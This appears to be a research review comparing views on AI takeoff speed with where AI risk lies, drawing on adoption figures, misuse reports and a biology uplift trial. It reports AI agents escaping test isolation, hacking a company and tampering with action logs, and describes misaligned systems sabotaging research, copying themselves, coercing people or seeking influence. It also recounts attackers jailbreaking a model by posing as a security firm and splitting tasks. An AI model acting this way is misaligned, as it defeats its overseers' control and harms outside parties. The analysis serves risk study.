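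Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this vulnerable state is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because nobody can prove that a complex system will never malfunction. Small annual risks do add up, and a 2% chance each year comes to about 45% over 30 years. But the conclusion assumes that society stays vulnerable for that long, whereas people could withdraw permissions or build better backups. The paper also uses "loss of control" for outcomes ranging from human extinction to bounded cases, which do great damage but which people can still contain at a high cost. A malfunction seems much more likely to cause a bounded case, because it doesn't give the system a goal that would make it resist repair.

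Misalignment is more dangerous when AI is widely adopted, because a misaligned system would no longer be confined to its developer's data centres. If banks, armies and power companies already used its predecessors to run their operations, a routine upgrade could put it in charge of all of them within days. A fast software takeoff after years of slow adoption would be especially hard to survive, because the developer would have little time to discover that its new system was misaligned, and the rest of the world would already have given AI the access it needed.

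## How fast AI is taken up inside AI companies and outside them

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve much faster. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Both changed the world, but people adopted them gradually and kept control of them. In Davidson's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor predict a slow impact takeoff.

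### Why use lags behind invention

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages and illustrates them with programming. Researchers invent a method, in this case the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters try the products, and some people now make simple apps with them. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organisations rearrange what they do around the technology. His example is extreme personalisation, which presumably means software made for one person's needs.

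These stages run at different speeds. A company can train a much better model within months, but it still has to build a reliable product. A high test score doesn't prove that the product is useful. Adaptation is slowest because it depends on how fast people and institutions can change. For example, factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around electricity.

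Quick early adoption can hide this delay. Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If he and Kapoor are right, most of the risk lies in external deployment. A model can't mislead doctors in a hospital that hasn't bought it, and a fault in it can't black out a city unless it is connected to the grid. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, an online law journal, explains that AI would have to spread much further before it could cause a catastrophe. If that takes decades, users and regulators can find many faults while the stakes are low. The most important safeguards would then be those that banks, hospitals and governments apply when they use AI.

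This assumes that AI systems need people to give them access before they can do great harm, but a system that is good at hacking may not. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during internal tests got onto the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, challenges the prediction of slow change itself. Its author accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but doesn't think this shows that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

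Narayanan and Kapoor's theory also fits AI companies less well than it fits other organisations. An AI company that uses its own model avoids much of the delay others face, because its staff built the model and can change it when it doesn't suit them. So even someone who accepts the theory should expect AI companies to adopt AI first.

### Uptake inside AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers this conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

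The choice of what to count can easily produce a difference of this size. Suppose Claude writes 800 of 1,000 production lines, and engineers also have it write 1,000 lines of scripts that they use once and delete. Claude's share is then 80% of production code and 90% of all code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted the 90% claim when the claim first circulated, about seven months after Amodei predicted that AI would soon reach that level.

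Google says AI writes 75% of its new code. The two companies may count differently, so this doesn't necessarily show that Google relies on AI less than Anthropic does. Google also told researchers that it uses AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, though "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI reported using AI assistance in practically every part of the company.

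Writing code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of the research Claude "leads". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI at level 3 "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, but none is at level 5, so people still supervise the 26% that Claude leads.

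Claude also does much of the measuring. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks for the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model that overrated AI's contribution would inflate the share, but if it did so equally in February and August, that would not explain most of the rise. The index might also have missed new kinds of work that people had moved on to. Anthropic compared recent tasks with those from January and found no increase in entirely new human tasks.

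OpenAI defines its progress by what a system can do. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

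The companies report all these figures themselves, and they sell the tools whose usefulness they are measuring. Staff surveys are especially doubtful. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. But loose definitions or generous ratings cannot easily explain a rise in AI's share of merged code from a few percent to 80%.

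### Uptake outside them

The number of organisations using AI is growing more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

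These surveys count firms, whereas Anthropic counts lines of code and research tasks. A firm can qualify as a user long before AI does most of its work, so the Census figure probably overstates how far AI has spread. A rough comparison is possible for code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. Comparing that with Anthropic's 80% exaggerates the difference, because many outside programmers use other AI tools and a commit can contain any number of lines, but measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

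Spending suggests much faster uptake. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 that he covers, it was growing eightfold a year. Revenue can grow this fast while the number of firms using AI rises slowly if existing customers use it much more heavily. Anthropic (2026) found that people use Claude mostly for a small range of tasks.

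A few organizations outside AI companies may therefore use AI heavily while most use it little. This makes slow average adoption less reassuring, because if power companies or armies were among the early heavy users, society could depend on AI in dangerous ways while most firms had hardly started using it. But if there were only a few heavy users, regulators would also have fewer organizations to watch.

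### More work, but less extra progress

Three kinds of evidence suggest that much of the extra activity that comes with adopting AI does not lead to faster progress. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied how AI affected software development, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. McKinsey asked companies about their use of AI and their profits. For Anthropic, the best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

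| Who | Change in activity | Change in results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About eight times as much merged code per engineer as in 2024 | Models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 |
| Software developers | Coding activity up by as much as 180% | Releases up by 30%, with no matching rise in downloads |
| Companies in McKinsey's survey | Share of large companies scaling up agents up from 27% to 40% | Share reporting any effect on operating profit flat at 37% |

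The twofold figure for Anthropic is uncertain. METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Employees' own estimates are much higher, but METR regards them as very weak evidence. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

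Part of the explanation is that the tasks AI can't do slow down the rest of the research. A commenter under a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa of METR applied this to the eightfold increase in code. If a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half on other work that every experiment needs, even instantaneous coding could only double the number of experiments, and therefore the amount of code. For instantaneous coding to produce eight times as much code, the researcher would have had to spend seven eighths of the week coding beforehand.

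That seems too high for most researchers. More likely, AI has also sped up their other work, or they are writing code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. Anthropic gives examples of such code. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they probably did much less to bring the next model closer than four years of research would have.

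Speeding up one part of the work also creates delays in others. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and employees have far more ideas than they can pursue. Programmers outside Anthropic are producing more code too. GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025, but by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. Demirer and colleagues found a small rise in releases, which gives little reason to expect fourteen times as much useful software.

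These findings are difficult for both sides. Someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did has to explain how the AI-written share of Anthropic's code rose from very little to 80% in about 15 months. The rise happened in internal deployment, so it supports concern about internal use even if the rest of the economy takes decades to catch up.

Eight times the code came with only about twice the progress, which anyone who expects automated research to accelerate without limit has to explain. Even so, doubling progress fits two years of advances into one. Whether the pace keeps rising depends partly on how quickly AI can clear the new bottlenecks. Anthropic already has Claude review code before merging it. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That would help a lot, but people would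 still have had to find the rest. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders would have had trouble detecting even the twofold pace. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for public signs of a fast takeoff before acting.

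### What the two groups agree on

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Two months later they published a joint statement with writers of that forecast, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), describes a two-day workshop that summer where participants tried and failed to identify strong disagreements about the near future.

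Both groups expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will hold up the rest, so progress will accelerate, "but not dramatically so". They also expect firms to hand tasks to AI gradually, as they come to trust it with each one. Both groups agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all.

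*AI 2027* predicts rapid progress once AI fully automates AI research, which a company could do internally. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't come from a laboratory alone, because developers would need feedback from real-world use, and this would limit the speed of progress. If they are right, the most dangerous systems could appear only after outsiders had used earlier ones extensively; otherwise, such systems could first appear in internal deployment. In this dispute, takeoff speed and the location of risk both depend on how much AI needs to learn from the world outside the company.

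METR's assessment provides an early test of the shared prediction. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Claude is far from strong AGI as the two groups define it, so if Cotra is right, research has accelerated earlier than they expected. But the joint statement gives no number for a dramatic acceleration, so someone who regards a doubling as modest could still say that the prediction has held. The two groups also expected AI to work mostly as a tool at this stage, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use it mainly as an assistant.

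Both groups think that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Their examples include data centres and technology companies as well as nuclear weapons, so this applies to internal deployment too. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI started to improve itself.

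Both groups therefore want information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents to reach the public quickly. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster too.

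## Internal and external risks that do not depend on takeoff speed

AI can do serious harm even if its progress never accelerates. Spies can steal a model before its release, and criminals can misuse one that anybody can buy. These dangers already exist at today's pace, though a fast takeoff could make them worse or leave less time to prepare for them.

### Dangers before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before its public release. That approach suits cars, toys and medicines, which mainly endanger their users. METR accepts that such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers. But a powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, even before its release.

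Theft is the simplest example. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring. METR points out that the risk of theft makes training a model harder to reverse than using it. A company can withdraw a model that customers abuse, and it can stop using one that misbehaves internally, but thieves can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. Keeping the model secret gives some protection but leaves the public unprepared, since people who don't know that AI can produce a photorealistic image of any scene are easier to fool with one.

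In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Acharya and Delaney argue that internal systems are a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage. They expect the attackers to include governments and think the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers.

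Employees already have access to internal models, and METR worries that some might misuse them for ideological or practical reasons. Tests that begin after internal use has started come too late to prevent this. A coup would require a system far ahead of everyone else's, but an employee could use a helpful-only model to hack a former employer without that lead.

The model itself might also cause the harm. METR suggests that a misaligned system could sabotage research, secretly copy itself, or persuade or coerce people to support it. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone uses the model.

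The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that internal deployment can harm an outside company without any customer using the system. Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents being tested sought private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The break-in required agents that were good at hacking, but it did not require AI progress to be accelerating.

### Misuse of released models

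In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. To get Claude's help, the attackers pretended to work for a security firm and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent.

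People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, while Claude did 80–90% of the work by Anthropic's own estimate. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret. The 80–90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work, not how much extra damage AI let them do. AI may matter more to people who, unlike governments, can't hire human hackers.

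Some evidence suggests that such people have caught up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every type of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, now works in a similar way. One suspected member of a criminal network broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to rewrite its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Such rewriting takes away much of the time that defenders used to gain by learning to recognise an attacker's tools.

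All these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation. Attackers could therefore do a lot of damage with models much less capable than the company's best. The shortage of Fable cases is only weak evidence that Fable's stronger safeguards work, since Fable 5 had been public for little more than two months by the end of August.

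### Testing whether AI helps a novice make a virus

Biological weapons could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but evidence about AI's effect on them is harder to get. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested some of the laboratory skills involved. They randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups had internet access, and one also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

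The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few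 participants had finished.

The comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% is weak evidence by itself. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but success was so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The combined estimate is more useful. It is consistent with a modest benefit but makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these participants and models.

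A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project. But the trial may have understated what AI can do, because some people barely used it and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. One of the people who ran the trial notes in a piece for METR (2026) that it directly tested only whether AI helps novices. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be substantially harder.

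AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one test of practical virology questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

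Laboratory evidence from the UK's AISI is also more worrying than the trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. AISI also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But Transformer doesn't give a success rate for novices without AI on those tasks, and the trial was informative because it made that comparison.

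According to Homeland Security Newswire, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed the trial participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore probably not the only reason for the poor results. Better models can correct bad advice, though they may do less for someone who can't keep cells alive. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, so its results are weak grounds for confidence about current ones.

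Even a clear improvement in laboratory skill wouldn't raise the risk of an outbreak by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a wish to kill people, none of which the trial measured.

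### Why incident counts can't rank catastrophic risks

Counting known incidents is a poor way to compare the risks of internal and external deployment, because almost all the incidents are small harms or failed attempts, and one engineered pandemic could do more damage than all of them together. Such a count would make external deployment look far more dangerous. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, while Chan and colleagues cite only a handful of reports about AI agents misbehaving in cybersecurity tests.

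Catastrophes are also so rare that a short record is weak evidence about which kind is more likely. If one kind had a 2% chance of happening each year, a three-year record would contain no example about 94% of the time. With a 10% annual chance, it would still contain none about 73% of the time.

The number of known incidents also depends on detection. Anthropic finds misuse through automated safeguards and human investigators, so bans can rise because detection has improved. It sees only how its own models are used, and it says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no account for a company to ban. But far more people use public models than work at AI companies, so external incidents would be more common even if each use carried the same risk.

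Inside a company, the people who hold the evidence usually also decide whether to publish it. Delaney and colleagues name California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws relevant to internal use. But Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify what companies must measure. If an internal system breaks into another company, the victim can report it, but nobody outside would notice a model passing a hidden flaw to its successor, and the developer might not notice either.

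### What faster progress changes

At any takeoff speed, a thief's chance of getting a company's model weights depends mainly on the company's security. Faster progress would make the weights more valuable to steal by widening the gap between the company's internal models and public ones, but a stolen copy would also become outdated sooner. The thief would have to use it quickly or have enough chips to continue the research. A rogue employee can do limited damage at any speed, but could do much more with a system that nobody else can match.

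Takeoff speed doesn't change where the main safeguards belong. A company needs internal safeguards to prevent the theft of an unreleased model, even though the thief would do the damage elsewhere. It needs safeguards in external deployment to stop customers from misusing a released model.

Faster progress affects misuse mainly by shortening the warning time. Chan and colleagues think defence might keep up in cybersecurity because AI can speed up both attackers and defenders, although organisations may be slow to act. Biological defence is more likely to fall behind. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The danger would be greater if models capable of helping with biological weapons arrived before adequate safeguards.

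Researchers would also have less time to measure the danger. The biology trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and AI companies launched four frontier models while it was running. The organiser writing for METR suggests running such trials about every six months and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are bad. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, an eight-week trial would span about 18 months of progress at today's pace, and the six months between trials would span five years. The plan also works only for models that a company can still correct after release, which excludes open-weight and stolen models.

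A slow takeoff gives people more time to secure model weights, develop safeguards and prepare vaccines. It also gives attackers more years to use the models they already have, so small yearly risks add up unless defences improve.

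## Whether views on takeoff predict views on where risk lies

People who expect a fast takeoff often worry most about what happens inside an AI company, while those who expect a slow one often worry most about what happens outside it. This pairing goes back at least to late 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on a blog. Yudkowsky expected a single project to improve its AI so quickly that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson expected the gains to spread across the economy. Other writers have since paired takeoff speed and the location of risk differently, and their reasons suggest that speed is only one of several factors in where someone sees the danger.

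### The 2008 debate

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson opened by imagining a company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to build better tools. UberTool sells almost nothing and keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. In today's terms, it relies on internal deployment. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

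Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at building tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Narayanan and Kapoor now similarly say that developers of strong AGI would need feedback from real-world use.

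Yudkowsky replied that people like Engelbart had never been able to improve the most important tool, the human brain. Evolution produced better animals and scientists produced better theories, but natural selection and the brain hardly changed. An AI that could redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements, so he saw little point in predicting its progress from past growth rates. Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested. He argued that if it were right, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, yet the three increases look about equally large.

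Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what would let one competitor dominate the rest. Hanson listed factors such as whether earlier wins help a firm win again, whether firms depend on each other for supplies, and how easily information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several more factors, including recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Most of the factors other than recursivity concern how evenly the gains spread, not speed.

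Near the end of their debate, Hanson suggested that if a takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before. On his view, even a takeoff lasting years could stay inside one project if its staff kept the secret.

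Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed at least as much about whether one project would capture the gains from AI as about how quickly the gains would come. Hanson thought the economy could double within months, but others remember his view as a slow takeoff. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger who followed the debate recalls that Hanson expected "a gradual affair", like the agricultural or industrial revolution. A post on Econlib endorses his view as "gradual and decentralized", as if the two went together.

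### Nine positions compared

The table lists nine later positions, and "inferred" marks a view that the authors imply but don't state. The entry for Christiano comes from *What failure looks like* (2019). The entry for Google DeepMind draws partly on passages that Stix and colleagues quote from the company's safety work.

| Who | Date | Expected takeoff | Where the main risk lies | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
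| AI Futures Project | 2025–26 | Fast: months from automated research to superintelligence in *AI 2027* | Internal, although the "direct catastrophe" follows public release | The internal system determines its successor's goals |
| Davidson | 2023–25 | About three years, with a substantial chance of less than one | Internal (inferred) | Misaligned systems could corrupt their successors, and a few people could seize power |
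| Apollo Research | 2025 | "Runaway AI progress" is possible | Internal | The best systems "will first exist internal to the AI company" |
| METR | 2025 | None assumed | Before release as well as after, with no ranking | Theft, misuse by staff, misaligned AI agents |
| Kulveit and colleagues | 2025 | "Incremental", at least for the sake of the argument | External: economy, culture and states | "More competitive machine alternatives to humans" |
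| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Decades for the economic effects | External (inferred) | People and organisations adopt technology slowly |
| Christiano | 2019 | Slow enough for "reasonably broad deployment" | External if slow, "within an AI lab" if fast | Faster progress makes broad deployment less likely |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Approximately continuous | Partly internal (inferred) | AI will do most of the thinking in safety research |
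| OpenAI | 2023–26 | Slow enough to learn from each release (inferred) | External (inferred) | Gradual release lets society adapt |

The table leaves out Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who commented on *Beware delaying public deployment*, because its author doesn't say whether Greenblatt agreed. The author writes in a personal capacity, so the first row may not describe everyone at the AI Futures Project.

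The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor fit the pattern best, because they disagree about both takeoff speed and where risk lies, for connected reasons. Apollo Research fits less clearly than its row suggests. Stix and colleagues chose to study internal deployment and limited themselves to two threats, so they were bound to find the danger there. Two of them, Charlotte Stix and Annika Hallensleben, also worked on *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which describes how wide adoption could leave society vulnerable.

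Kulveit and colleagues say that "even an incremental increase" in AI capabilities could disempower people. The danger they describe doesn't require a fast takeoff, though they could still expect one. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, have also studied the fast case in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

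### Christiano's two ways to lose control

Christiano doubts that catastrophe will look like a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. He describes two ways people could lose control in a world that has adopted AI widely, one slow and one sudden.

The slow way begins with developers training AI by trial and error to reach goals that people can measure. They can train a system to reduce reported crime much more easily than to prevent crime, which is hard to measure. Police forces might therefore use AI that reduces complaints by hiding failures and giving people a false sense of security, and companies might use AI that raises profits by manipulating customers. For a while, people would notice and fix the worst cases. Eventually society would become too complex to fix without more AI, which developers would also have trained on measurable goals. Christiano thinks there may never be a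 moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The sudden way begins with AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because doing so gains it more influence. If people give more power to systems that seem helpful and honest, they also reward the systems that are best at seeming so. Influence-seeking systems could spread through the economy and behave well for years.

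At some point, society would depend on so many influence-seeking systems that it couldn't recover if they all failed together. These systems would then have less to gain from cooperating with people than from controlling the aftermath. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off a chain of failures. There might also be no visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

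A slow takeoff can therefore end in a sudden loss of control as well as in gradual decline. Christiano's view of where risk lies, however, fits the pattern closely. He writes that broad deployment "becomes less and less likely as things get faster", and that the same basic problems would then occur inside an AI lab. Although he mainly describes the slow case, this is the clearest statement of the link between speed and location in any of the nine positions.

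In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, "the ship has sailed". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

*Beware delaying public deployment* places the point of no return earlier, when a company lets a misaligned system run its research. In both accounts, the bad goals arise in training and the final harm happens outside the company. The accounts differ mainly in how long people can still correct the mistake. A slower takeoff gives them more chances, because AI systems will sometimes fail visibly before the stakes are too high. But Christiano warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that persuades them to address the underlying problem.

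### Other exceptions

METR worries about internal use without assuming any acceleration. It compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. It mentions AI that could automate AI research only as one example of a dangerous ability, alongside building advanced biological weapons. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades could therefore accept METR's whole argument. METR also doesn't claim that internal risks are larger than external ones.

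Google DeepMind assumes that AI progress is approximately continuous, which rules out sudden jumps but not a fast takeoff. The company also expects to delegate more and more research to AI, until AI does "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". If that AI were misaligned, it could sabotage the work meant to detect misalignment while deployed internally. Google DeepMind could therefore have good reason to worry about internal risk even if progress never jumps.

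OpenAI has treated gradual release as a safety policy, so that people can get used to each system before a stronger one arrives. This works best if takeoff is slow enough for the lessons of one release to influence the next. But a cautious release can also mean a longer period of internal use. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, its voice-imitation model, in late 2022 and kept it internal for over a year while it did safety research and designed safeguards. In 2026 the US government restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Because OpenAI didn't choose that delay, it isn't evidence of the company's view of takeoff, but it could widen the gap between internal and public models as much as a voluntary one.

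Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, take a software intelligence explosion seriously and expect companies to use the relevant systems internally first. But the first danger they list is that society couldn't adapt quickly enough to biological attacks, cyberattacks and lost jobs, most of which would come from AI in use outside the company. They also discuss loss of control and the erosion of checks on power, which could begin inside the company. Because the paper is joint, it doesn't show how each author would rank these dangers, but it does show that people who take a fast takeoff seriously needn't expect all the harm to start in one place.

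### What explains the exceptions

Where someone thinks the risk lies probably depends most on which threat they have in mind. In METR's view, whether testing just before release is enough depends on whether most of the risk comes from "malicious end-users or mass adoption", not on takeoff speed.

In *Beware delaying public deployment*, which kind of deployment looks more dangerous can depend on the threat, even though the author's expectations about takeoff stay the same. For misaligned takeover and extreme concentration of power, the author thinks internal deployment matters most and delaying public release is likely to do harm. For catastrophic misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, the author thinks delay probably reduces the risk in the short term. The effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and after that the author suspects delay does more harm than good.

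People may also work on the most dangerous future instead of the most likely one. Davidson's best guess was a takeoff of about three years, yet much of his work is about what could go wrong inside a company during a faster one. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 25% chance and, if it happens, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that starts inside a company. A slow takeoff has a 75% chance and, if it happens, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that starts elsewhere. The fast takeoff contributes 7.5 percentage points of risk and the slow one 3.75, so two thirds of the risk is internal even though a slow takeoff is three times as likely.

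The number of leading companies matters too. Hanson pointed out that with more competitors, the best one's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average grows. If the quality of companies' AI systems follows a bell curve, the best of three companies will typically be 0.85 standard deviations ahead of both the runner-up and the average. The best of ten will typically be only 0.54 ahead of the runner-up, but 1.54 ahead of the average. A larger field should therefore reassure someone who fears that one company will dominate its closest rivals, but not someone who fears that the leading companies will leave everybody else behind.

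These numbers would change if information leaked easily, because weaker companies could copy stronger ones. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, competitive advantage comes up in 12 of the 25 transcripts as a reason to keep research-capable models internal. Only three include doubts that a company could keep its lead, for example because employees change jobs or spies steal secrets. People who agree on takeoff speed could still disagree about where risk lies if they disagree about how well companies keep secrets.

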